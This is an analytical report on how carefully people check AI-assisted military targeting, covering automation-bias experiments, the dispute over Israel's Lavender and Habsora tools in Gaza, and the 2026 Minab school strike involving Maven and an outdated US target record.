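Little research has measured how much a shorter review harms accuracy. In the survey by Horowitz and Kahn, participants changed their answers about three or four percentage points more often in the harder rounds. In those rounds, participants had less time and the aircraft was more obscured, so the effect of time alone is unknown. None of these experiments compared two minutes with two hours, or tested the 20-second reviews that officers have described in Gaza.

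More time doesn't help by itself, either. In the drone experiment, participants could look at the unmarked image for as long as they wanted, and most still deferred to a robot whose answers were random.

### The case for the tools

Supporters can point out that unaided people also make serious mistakes. The students and young graduates in the aircraft experiment were right 52 per cent of the time in practice, even with no time limit. If a machine is right much more often than its users, they should usually defer to it.

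Suppose a cadet is right 77 per cent of the time and a machine 95 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree in about 26 per cent of cases, and the machine is right in 85 per cent of those. A cadet who always defers to the machine when they disagree will be right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for one who always keeps the first answer. If the machine were right only half the time, the cadet would do better to ignore it. An officer therefore can't know how much to trust a tool without knowing how accurate it is in the place where it is being used and for the kind of target involved.

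The tools may also let analysts see more. In Barisha, Maven detected something people had missed. Software that can spot a vehicle could in principle also spot a family walking towards a workshop. The experiment by Holbrook and colleagues suggests that people would be fairly ready to call off an attack if the software recommended it.

Consistency is another advantage. A fixed model gives the same record the same score at the start and end of a shift, while a tired analyst may not. But if the model wrongly scores frequent deliveries as suspicious, it will do so for every driver in the country, whereas a hundred analysts would probably not all make the same mistake.

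There is much less evidence that the tools have spared civilians. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's developer, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the published reply includes no figures. The 18th Airborne Corps example concerns speed and staff numbers. The Vincennes case is better evidence. The crew would have spared the airliner if they had believed their equipment, which shows that a correct warning can save lives, but only if people heed it.

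### What might make people check better

One common proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. All the participants in the drone and aircraft experiments did this, and in the drone experiment most of them still changed their answers when the robot disagreed. So recording a first judgement is not enough to protect people from bad advice, but it does let a supervisor count later how often officers abandoned a right answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate for a while before the advice appears, or showing it only on request. Similar measures reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals, a very different task from choosing military targets.

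Somewhat better evidence supports showing the sources and their dates. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found the most effective designs encourage people to question a result and verify it independently. According to the same research, explanations can increase misplaced trust if they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. In the driver's case, a line that reads "0.87 because of repeated visits to a weapons site" might only make the score more convincing. A link to the seven-month-old delivery note, with its date, would give the officer something to check.

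An army could also plant known errors among the nominations and count how many its reviewers catch. Research on machines of varying accuracy indirectly supports this, since people stay more alert when they expect mistakes, but none of the experiments described here tested it in a targeting cell. Measuring the catch rate precisely would take a fairly large number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches six out of ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 26 to 88 per cent. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50 to 70 per cent.

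Planted errors have to look like real ones. A file in which two brothers share a phone would show much more about how carefully reviewers check than an obvious error, such as a nomination for a building in the middle of a lake. The army would also need a reliable way to remove every planted nomination before anyone could act on it.

Publishing rejection rates would be cheaper. On its own, a low rate could mean that the tool is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. It becomes more useful if the army also investigates a random sample and estimates how many nominations are wrong:

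largest possible share of errors caught = rejection rate ÷ share of nominations that are wrong

If 10 per cent of nominations are wrong and officers reject 2 per cent, they catch at most a fifth of the errors. A high rejection rate is weaker evidence of how well officers check than a low one, because officers who know someone is watching the rate could reject names at random to raise it.

Training may help, as the West Point results suggest, but it can't make up for bad orders. Kahn and colleagues note that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior officers are at fault rather than the person at the screen. Senior officers are also at fault if they order staff to review more nominations than anyone could read.

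The most direct way to give reviewers enough time is to limit how many nominations the software may pass on. If 20 reviewers work ten hours a day and spend half an hour on each file, the limit would be 400 a day. Experiments have not tested such limits, and one drawback is that a real rocket workshop at number 401 would have to wait until the next day. A limit also gives the ranking model more influence over which files get reviewed. If it ranks men who make many phone calls highly, reviewers will spend their time on those men, so they should occasionally be given a few files from further down the list.

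## Whether Lavender and Habsora are databases or systems that label targets

Two Israeli tools, Lavender and Habsora ("the Gospel" in English), are the subject of the most detailed public dispute about how carefully people check targeting software. Lavender holds information about people, while Habsora deals with buildings and other objects. The IDF calls Lavender a database, but Israeli officers who used it have described a program that scored people and marked them for attack.

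### The Israeli military's account

In its longer public explanation, the IDF says that Habsora combines data from separate datasets and suggests physical objects that may have a military connection. It says an analyst then examines the suggestion, its sources and any other relevant information before deciding whether the object is a military objective. The IDF describes Lavender as a "general-purpose database" that organises existing intelligence and connects data points about members of armed groups in Gaza.

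A standing procedure of the Intelligence Directorate covers both tools. It requires a trained analyst to identify every target, and the analyst may not rely solely on a suggestion from Habsora or a person's inclusion in Lavender. After an authorised intelligence officer has approved the identification, an operational commander decides whether to strike. Civilian harm is assessed separately for each attack.

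In April 2024 the IDF went further and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one, in a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). In its longer explanation, last updated in October 2026, the IDF makes the narrower claim that the tools do not select targets autonomously or replace the analyst. It neither confirms nor denies there that Lavender computes scores.

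The IDF described its software as having a bigger role before Lavender was criticized. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time. This is a reporter's paraphrase, and "select" may have meant "suggest for review". The IDF also had a reason in 2023 to exaggerate what its software could do, and has had a reason to play it down since.

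### What six intelligence officers described

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with Local Call, is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and used AI to find targets. The IDF denies their main claims.

According to these officers, Lavender learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The army listed people above a threshold, which it lowered on days when it ran out of targets. At its peak, the list had 37,000 names. A senior officer called B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so it needed a way to find them once it decided to attack members of any rank.

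For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was only an aid. Intelligence staff then checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas. After that, the officers say, the army let them adopt the names of supposed junior members without looking at the underlying intelligence. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, confirming only that the person was male, which he could tell quickly from a voice. The army assumed that the groups' military wings had no women, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake, but this check could not reveal whether Lavender had marked the wrong man.

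Officers then entered the names into tracking programs, including one called "Where's Daddy?" that alerted an officer when a listed man entered his family home. The air force would then bomb the house, usually at night. One source recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two sources said that the army was prepared to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior member. The IDF says that it assesses each strike individually, and it denies that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

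Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what "Where's Daddy?" reportedly does, but could not confirm how the tool works. The organization does not class any of these tools as an autonomous weapon system, and neither do critics of the bombing. In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, experts attribute the deaths in Gaza to human decisions.

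### What the reported figures imply

At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews would take about 206 hours. One person working ten hours a day could finish them in three weeks. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list would include 3,700 people who did not belong on it.

These figures show the scale of the claims, but they are not counts of actual reviews or deaths. The list had 37,000 names only at its peak, and the officers don't say that anyone reviewed every name or how many of those people the army attacked. B. said only that it "took out thousands".

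The estimate of 3,700 also depends on a test whose details are not public. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7 to 13 per cent, which would mean about 2,600 to 4,800 people on a list of that length. Lowering the threshold would normally have raised the error rate.

It is also unclear what staff counted as a correct result. They reportedly tested for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition of affiliation, some of the 90 per cent counted as correct may have been civilians whom the army had no right to attack.

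The 10 per cent figure may not include another kind of mistake. According to B., most of Lavender's errors happened because a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or someone else. In such a case the army could have the right name on its list and still follow the wrong person home. A soldier in *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary about the bombing, described a strike on the flat of a man who had gone out and left his phone behind. The soldier said the man's two young daughters were at home and both died (*Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, 2026). Checking whether the man belonged to Hamas would not have prevented their deaths.

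### How well other evidence supports the officers

Some of the evidence for scoring comes from the Israeli military. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave a lecture at Tel Aviv University about a tool for "finding new terrorists". He said that it ranked people by how similar they were to known militants, that his unit set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The military had first used the tool in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology.

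Eight months before the war, an IDF officer described a system very like the one the IDF denied using in April 2024. The two statements are hard to reconcile, though the IDF may have stopped using the tool by the time of the denial, or it may distinguish between measuring a person's likeness to terrorists and predicting that the person is one.

Law professor Michael Schmitt gives a careful defence of the tools in the Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024). He calls Lavender a "smart database" with no predictive function, meaning that it does not anticipate who might join an armed group. A score for whether someone already belongs to one would be a different kind of prediction. Schmitt relies on the IDF's explanations, press reports and conversations with targeting experts, and says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the IDF uses either tool.

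*Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a separate Washington Post investigation that the NZ Herald reprinted, is based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. Three people confirmed that Lavender gives scores. Two said analysts had needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to validate a Lavender prediction, and that the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said poorly trained staff in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times staff only had to confirm that the target was male.

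The Post's findings support +972 on the main point, but suggest that practice varied. Vetting names and places from Lavender and Habsora could take from three minutes to five hours, far longer than B.'s 20 seconds. Staff probably spent longer on suspected commanders than on junior members. One of +972's sources defended spending less time on junior members, saying that in war "there is no time to incriminate every target".

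The Post also reported that the target centre had about 300 soldiers. If all of them had worked ten hours a day on nothing else, they could have given each of the 37,000 names a three-hour check in 37 days. Since they had other work, it would have taken longer. The army could therefore have checked the whole list properly, but only by attacking much more slowly.

It is unclear how independent the reports are of each other, because both news organisations protect their sources and outsiders cannot tell whether some people spoke to both. The film *NAZA* raises the same problem, since its co-director, Yuval Abraham, wrote the +972 investigation. WBOI's *Cloaked in anonymity, Israeli soldiers describe mass civilian killings in 'NAZA'* (2026) also notes that the press had already published much of what the film presents. The film has 24 anonymous military interviewees, but The Times of Israel's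 *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* says they talk about different subjects, and mentions one who describes an AI system for identifying Hamas members. It also objects that the film-makers did not ask the IDF for a response before the film's release. The film-makers say they checked testimony against classified documents and interviewed more than 100 people familiar with the systems.

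The IDF says that intelligence staff often see only the early stages of planning and may mistake a preliminary estimate for a final decision. The Jewish Chronicle's *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* makes a similar criticism, but also reports that The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that the interviewees included people involved in final authorisation. The IDF's objection is a good reason to be cautious about how many civilian deaths commanders accepted. It is a weaker answer to the claim about 20-second reviews, because intelligence officers themselves work on identifying targets.

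The six officers also disagree about dates. One, E., said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, and that the army stopped it mainly to save bombs. Others said the army began adopting Lavender's lists automatically about two weeks into the war, and one said tens of thousands of names went into the tracking systems a few weeks later. They may have worked in different units or misremembered. If E. is right about the whole army, it may have attacked far fewer people from the automatic lists than the figure of 37,000 suggests.

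### Whether the tools add new intelligence

The argument that Lavender is only a database rests on three claims. The first is that the tools produce no new intelligence. That may be true of each record, but B. said that the army did not know who the junior members were. If so, a list of 37,000 supposed members gave analysts new information, or guesses that they could mistake for knowledge.

The IDF's own description of Habsora casts doubt on the claim that it is only a database. If the software suggests one shed rather than the one next door, it has made a comparison that neither shed's records contain. According to the Post, the military also trained software to search thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging of rocket pits. The fabric was already in the pictures, but nobody could use that information until a person or a program recognised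 it.

Speed matters here, as it did with SKYNET. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the machine produced 100 a day.

The Post's reporting also suggests that software did some of the assessment of sources that the IDF credits to analysts. The military used programs to process Arabic, and an analyst who relies on their output is reading a machine's interpretation of a call. An internal audit found that some of these programs misinterpreted slang. Hamas members often used *batikh* (watermelon) as code for a bomb, and the system could not distinguish the code from ordinary talk about fruit.

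Schmitt offers a good defense of the tools. Analysts can overlook information in a large collection, and software that finds all of it may show them that a record is out of date or that a suspect is innocent. He thinks failing to use the tools could sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions.

That argument is strongest when the analyst already has a suspect. In Schmitt's example, the army intercepts a call about a future rocket attack, and an analyst looks up everything Lavender has on the caller. The six officers instead say that Lavender supplied the name and that the score was the reason for suspicion. The same database could be used in both ways, so the IDF and the officers may both be describing real uses of it.

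### Whether being on the list means being approved

The second claim is that a person on Lavender's list is not yet an approved target. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, and his colleague Gal Dahan defend this view in *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024). They explain that an intelligence officer's decision goes to a "target room", where legal advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers review it and sometimes reject it. They therefore call the process that +972 described "very preliminary". But they also say that the reported 20-second checks would be alarming if the account is accurate, and that tools like Lavender need a legal review as a means of warfare.

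The six officers do not say that Lavender could order a strike either. B. says that after he had confirmed that a person was male, someone still had to examine the expected harm to civilians, and the army also had to find the man at home. Both sides therefore agree that a name on the list was not enough by itself for an attack.

However, these later steps mostly dealt with other questions, such as where the man was, how many people were with him and which bomb to use. If the officers are right, nobody checked whether a man Lavender had labelled a junior member really belonged to the armed group, so the label decided that question even though the strike still needed approval.

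Members of the target room could in principle have reconsidered the label, but only if they knew it came from software. A former senior official told the Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human analysts. An analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but a commander who saw only the report had no particular reason to ask for it.

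Software also helped estimate harm to civilians. A soldier told the Post that his unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza with a simple formula that divided the number of people in a district, estimated from the phones connected to a nearby tower, by the number who normally lived there. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the system showed green, and the case could go to a commander. The soldier objected that the formula did not count children without phones or people whose phones had no power.

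This error could be large. According to Human Rights Watch, Gaza had 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, for about 2.3 million people. Even with every resident at home and every phone working, a typical district would have shown phones for only 45 per cent of its people. Unless the program corrected for this, a district where 55 per cent of the residents remained would have looked about 25 per cent full.

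The IDF and the officers also interpret the reported limit of 15 or 20 civilian deaths differently. The IDF acknowledges using numerical thresholds, but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that this officer still had to judge whether the harm would be excessive. According to *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted*, an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve attacks, even on low-ranking fighters, that risked up to 20 civilian deaths. Under pressure to find more targets, officers could easily come to treat the limit of their authority as an acceptable number of deaths for every strike.

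### Whether the analyst's check was independent

The third claim is that an analyst examines each case independently. The rule requiring two pieces of human-derived intelligence could have provided such a check if the pieces came from different sources. Suppose each piece wrongly supported the listing of one in five of the 3,700 people listed by mistake, and these errors were independent. Requiring two pieces would leave 148 of them on the list, requiring one would leave 740, and requiring none would leave all 3,700.

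The army had other evidence for some strikes. According to the Post, the army obtained photographs of people in their homes and used facial recognition software to compare the faces with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches seemed accurate, but a match shows only that the person in the home is the person in the database entry. Some soldiers worried that nobody had confirmed these people were still active members.

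Changes at Unit 8200 may have made independent checks harder, because checking a model's interpretation of a phone call requires someone who understands Arabic. Three people told the Post that under its wartime commander, Yossi Sariel, the unit cut Arabic specialists and moved towards engineering. One of them said that by October 2023, 60 per cent of the unit's staff worked in engineering and technology, about twice the share ten years earlier.

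In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott tries to judge the checks from the speed of the bombing. The Israeli air force announced that it had hit 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott generously assumes that ten military lawyers were on duty at any time, which would have left each less than 17 minutes per target. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied that armies do not need a lawyer to review every file, and criticised Elliott for relying on unnamed sources in the press. The army had also approved some of these targets before the war. Most importantly, the 100 hours ended before the army reportedly began to adopt Lavender's lists automatically, so the bombing rate in that period can't show how long anyone spent on those names.

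There is some evidence of pressure from above. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu reportedly asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, answered that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets, and Netanyahu said he did not care about targets. This fits B.'s memory of superiors shouting for more targets, but Halevi's answer suggests that the army's leadership still treated approval as a real limit at that point.

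Ben Daniel concludes that a human's approval means very little when an army produces thousands of targets. The reports of reduced corroboration are much better evidence of weak checks than the number of targets is.

### Rules and practice side by side

Elliott suggests that the IDF describes what the tools are for and how its staff should use them, while the officers describe what people did with them in the first weeks of the war. This explains much of the disagreement:

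| | The IDF's rules | Reported wartime practice | Whether both can be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts get from Lavender | Cross-referenced records | Scores and lists of names | Yes, if the database also stores scores |
| How they identify a member | An independent examination, never Lavender alone | For junior members, sometimes only Lavender and a check that the person was male | Only if staff broke the rules or the army relaxed them |
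| Who approves the strike | A commander | A person, sometimes as a "rubber stamp" | Yes |
| How they judge civilian harm | Separately for each strike | With a fixed limit for junior members | Only if an officer still weighed each case below the limit |

Checking a person's sex does not meet the IDF's requirement that the analyst verify that the person fits the legal definition of a target, because being male is not part of that definition. One could argue that the check satisfied the separate rule against relying on Lavender alone, since it added one more fact.

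Habsora is more than a database even in the IDF's description, because it recommends objects for analysts to study. Lavender very probably labelled people too, given the 2023 lecture and the agreement between the two press investigations. Several people say that its label replaced an analyst's judgement for supposed junior members early in the war, but nobody has published enough evidence to show how many strikes this affected.

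The legal conclusions depend on the same uncertainty. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender violates international humanitarian law. Schmitt sees nothing inherently unlawful in either tool, but calls reports that analysts accepted the output without further assessment "especially troubling". Human Rights Watch says attacks that harm civilians would break the law if forces acted on the tools' output without enough scrutiny, as the press has reported they did, but it could not document when and where the military used the tools.

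### Records that could settle the dispute

The IDF probably has most of the evidence needed to resolve these questions:

| Record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| A copy of Lavender's entries from late October 2023 | Whether they included scores or labels |
| The history of the threshold | When the army lowered it, and on whose orders |
| The test of several hundred names | What "affiliated" meant, and whether the checkers used evidence that Lavender did not have |
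| The identification procedure in force that month, with any temporary orders | Whether the army had relaxed its own rules |
| Logs of opened files | How long analysts spent on each name, and which sources they read |
| Assessments after strikes | How often the dead included the intended person, and whether he was a fighter |

The IDF has a legitimate reason to keep some of these secret, because they would reveal intelligence sources. It could more safely publish how many of Lavender's names its analysts and target rooms rejected each week. With about 10 per cent of the names wrong, a rejection rate of 1 per cent would mean that most mistakes got through. A rate of 15 per cent would make it much harder to believe that staff usually checked only a person's sex.

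## How an outdated record and missed checks led to the Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a naval base, and a US target record reportedly still described it as military. That label seems to have come from an ordinary database entry, unlike the labels in the dispute over Lavender, which a model attached to people. The site went through several stages of review before the strike.

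### The strike and the death toll

The school, Shajareh Tayyebeh, taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs. Airwars (2026) reconstructed the morning's events from accounts by survivors, parents and Iranian media. When staff heard that war had started, they sent the children home and began phoning parents, but many families had half an hour or less to get there before the first missile hit at about 11:20.

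Accounts differ on the number of missiles and the time between them. Airwars counts at least two missiles, and Just Security counts three. A teacher who was in the yard remembered less than a minute between the first two, but a Red Crescent doctor said staff had time to move pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile then hit. A longer gap would have given the people in charge of the strike some chance to stop it.

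The school was almost certainly the intended target, not hit by a stray missile. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* found that over three days the only places hit within five kilometres were the school and at least six buildings in the compound next door. That compound belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful branch of Iran's armed forces with its own navy.

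Reported death tolls also differ. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers had died, according to Aydogan (2026). In April, Minab's prosecutor lowered an earlier total of 168 to 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents and an unborn child. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports that Amnesty International also gives 156 dead, 120 of them children. By October, Airwars had found the names of at least 157 people, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

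The Airwars figure is probably the most reliable, since its researchers looked for sources other than the Iranian government on each person. The state media figure may come from a misunderstanding, because the prosecutor and some early reports gave 168 as the total death toll, and someone may have repeated it as the number of children.

### What the US government has confirmed

The US government has publicly confirmed very little. As of June, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with US strikes on the IRGC base, according to Airwars. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a US mistake might have led to the strike, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report.

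Most of what is public about the target record comes from unnamed officials. Reuters first reported on 5 March that an internal inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Six days later, The New York Times reported the inquiry's preliminary finding that officers had used outdated data. The Washington Post (2026) and the AP, in KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, gave similar accounts, each citing one US official and one other person, so they may have spoken to the same people.

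The most detailed account of the inquiry is a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Its sources, all unnamed, are officials directly involved in the inquiry and more than two dozen other people. Commercial satellite images show the changes to the school, so those are much better established than the account of the inquiry.

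### How the entry stayed wrong

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building and the base as one compound, so a military label may have been correct then. Officials told The New York Times that the building was not always a school, and it is unclear exactly when the school opened.

By 2016, a fence separated the building from the base, the nearby watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances. Someone had painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. The Los Angeles Times describes a 2018 image that shows a football pitch, rows for school assembly and play markings on the ground. According to Brumfiel (2026), the clinic next door got its own wall in 2022 or 2023, which gave analysts another reason to look at the compound again. LiFO's *CNN για πλήγμα στο σχολείο στο Ιράν* (2026) reports that images from December 2025 showed dozens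 of people playing in the schoolyard. The school also had a website and had been online for years.

The US entry had therefore probably been out of date for about ten years. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main target database. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war, received DIA "target coding" that still labelled the building as military. The IRGC's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

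At least one analyst had reportedly noticed the change and, according to Bloomberg's sources, made notes about the site in 2019 in a system that was not connected to the main database. According to Aydogan's summary of a CNN report, however, a surveillance tool detected the changes. Both accounts probably refer to the same finding, which did not reach the people who drew up the strike list.

US rules allow an analyst to request a correction from whoever is responsible for a record. It isn't publicly known whether this analyst did so. Someone may have rejected or ignored a request, or the analyst may not have made one, perhaps assuming that a note in one system would reach the other.

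Later reviews apparently left the entry unchanged. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" despite the analyst's concerns. The letter refers to public reporting and doesn't describe what the reviewers examined, so it is weaker evidence than a finding from the inquiry. If the letter is right, the reviews may have done harm, because a recently reviewed entry looks more reliable than one that nobody has checked since 2013.

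### The warnings before the war

Senior commanders bypassed warnings from the military's own software that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, according to sources cited in July by Cohen in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. LiFO reports that the warnings were built into the system for developing targets, and that a senior officer had to approve adding a site with outdated intelligence to the strike list. Two of CNN's sources said commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

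Neither Centcom nor the White House has confirmed this, and published accounts do not make clear whether a commander saw a warning about this building or a general one about the Iranian data. Much of the intelligence behind the war's first targets was more than ten years old. If most entries on the list had the same warning, it could not have helped commanders identify the few that were dangerously wrong. But even a general warning would have been a good reason to check the list before using it.

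Analysts were updating the entries but had not finished when the strikes began. Aydogan reports that they started with mobile and higher-threat sites and left fixed sites like the school until later. That order makes sense if the aim is to hit as many targets as possible, because old coordinates are useless for a launcher that has moved. But a building's coordinates stay accurate when its use changes, so a strike based on an old entry could still hit a naval building that had become a school.

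### Which checks could have caught the error

In this reconstruction, people had at least six opportunities to prevent the strike:

| Stage | What reportedly or probably happened | What could have helped | Would it have worked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine updates after 2016 | The entry kept its military label | Comparing new satellite images with old ones every year or two | Very probably, since the fence and playground were visible |
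| The analyst's note in 2019 | It stayed in a separate system | Suspending the target until someone had answered the note | Probably, if that person looked at recent images |
| Later reviews | The site stayed on the target list | Looking for evidence outside the entry, such as the school's website | Probably |
| Warnings before the war | Commanders approved the strikes anyway | Leaving unchecked buildings off the first day's list | Yes, even if nobody had discovered the school |
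| Civilian-harm review | No specialist looked at the site | Mapping the civilian buildings around the base | Probably, if the specialists had enough time |
| Legal review | Lawyers relied on the entry | Asking for the date of the newest evidence | Only if someone then obtained newer evidence |

Most of these checks would have worked only if someone had used evidence from outside the database. More people could have read the same entry without finding anything wrong, as with the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. The New York Times reports that when DIA data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to update it with images or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies and studies satellite imagery. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had done this.

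Reuters also quoted advice to review target lists periodically and more closely. This need not take long. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare an old and a new image of a site, checking 1,000 sites would take 250 hours, or one ten-hour day for 25 analysts. The two intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the military's regional and other major commands, according to The New York Times. Unclear images would take longer, but a painted football pitch shouldn't be hard to spot.

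Leaving unchecked buildings off the list would have spared some that belonged to Iran's armed forces, and US planners wanted to paralyse those forces before they could respond. But the planners could have postponed the strikes on the riskiest entries, such as buildings at the edge of a compound that no one had looked at for years.

### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise the targets. By November, the Pentagon publicly put the number of targets hit in the first weeks at 13,000, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), which summarises an article in The Atlantic.

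The law requires attackers to verify a target as far as is feasible. Just Security considers it hard to reconcile the use of years-old data with this duty, since satellites could easily photograph the site and the school was visible in unclassified images. Lack of time would be a weak excuse, because the school was a fixed target and the United States had chosen when to attack.

The Pentagon had also cut the staff who specialised in protecting civilians. Around 200 people once did this work across the military, according to Straight Arrow News, which cites ProPublica. Bloomberg's sources said Hegseth's cuts left fewer than 20 and reduced Centcom's team from ten people to one. Officials later refilled a few of the posts to help with the Iran campaign.

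No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of the cuts and partly because the military had decided not to involve the teams in planning and operations. Such a review was not mandatory but had become routine in recent years. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) lists these teams and the use of several intelligence sources among the improvements US forces had made to reduce civilian harm.

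It is unclear whether the teams would have caught the error. Their work includes mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, and anyone mapping the area around the naval base would have had a good chance of finding the school. But if each site took an hour, one person working ten hours a day would need 100 days to check 1,000 sites, and the old team of ten would need ten days. Even the larger team would have had to choose which sites to check, and might not have chosen one that the database described as part of a naval base.

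### What Maven contributed

According to Bloomberg, staff entered the Minab site, with its old military classification, into Palantir's Maven Smart System along with other possible targets, and it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff took hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's objectives. With Maven, much of this work took several minutes.

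Officials involved in the inquiry said that some Centcom staff relied too much on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence about a target. It's not clear why the staff expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing suggests its software caused the mistake. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they said people who use such tools often come to understand them in ways that differ from the contract terms.

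Palantir's position is reasonable with respect to the DIA's label, because a company cannot be expected to know about every converted building in Iran. But a contract protects civilians only if the people using Maven know which checks it leaves to them. The age of the data would have gone unchecked if staff thought Maven was checking it and Palantir thought the staff were.

After the strike, Palantir reportedly added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target. They check for reasons to disqualify the target and for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to one person familiar with the work. The same person said the functions had already caught some anomalies, but gave no figures.

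Whether these functions are useful depends on what information they can reach. If Maven had compared the DIA entry with a current satellite image or the school's website, it might well have flagged the site. If it had only reread the entry, it would probably have found nothing wrong, because the entry may have been consistent. It could have found the analyst's 2019 note only if someone had connected the two systems. Staff also need to know which of these comparisons the software makes, or the new functions may encourage the same assumption that reportedly led them to rely on Maven before.

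### Human failure or too much trust in AI

Albergotti (Semafor, March 2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that people had made the fatal mistake. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign said the site had probably been on a list that the United States had compiled over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Human reviewers would normally check such a site again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they noticed something odd, they could ask for computer vision software to compare images of the site, but it is unclear whether anyone did.

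Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because it can process far more images and public information than people can. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake.

The Bloomberg investigation, published six months later, lists overreliance on AI among several causes. The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Neither indicates that software created the wrong label, and the old entry could have led to the same strike without Maven. Bloomberg's sources say instead that staff were less careful because they expected software to find mistakes, which would also be a human failure.

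The experiments described earlier mostly tested whether people follow wrong advice from a machine. In Minab, the problem may have been that Maven gave no warning and staff took this to mean the data was fine.

Albergotti's argument that AI could have prevented the strike is plausible, but it assumes that someone has set up the software to look for changes. The United States already had software that could compare satellite images, and it did not prevent the strike. Albergotti also calls the changes in the images "subtle". Pink walls and a playground do not seem subtle, although reviewers who saw only an old photograph would have had no reason to suspect anything.

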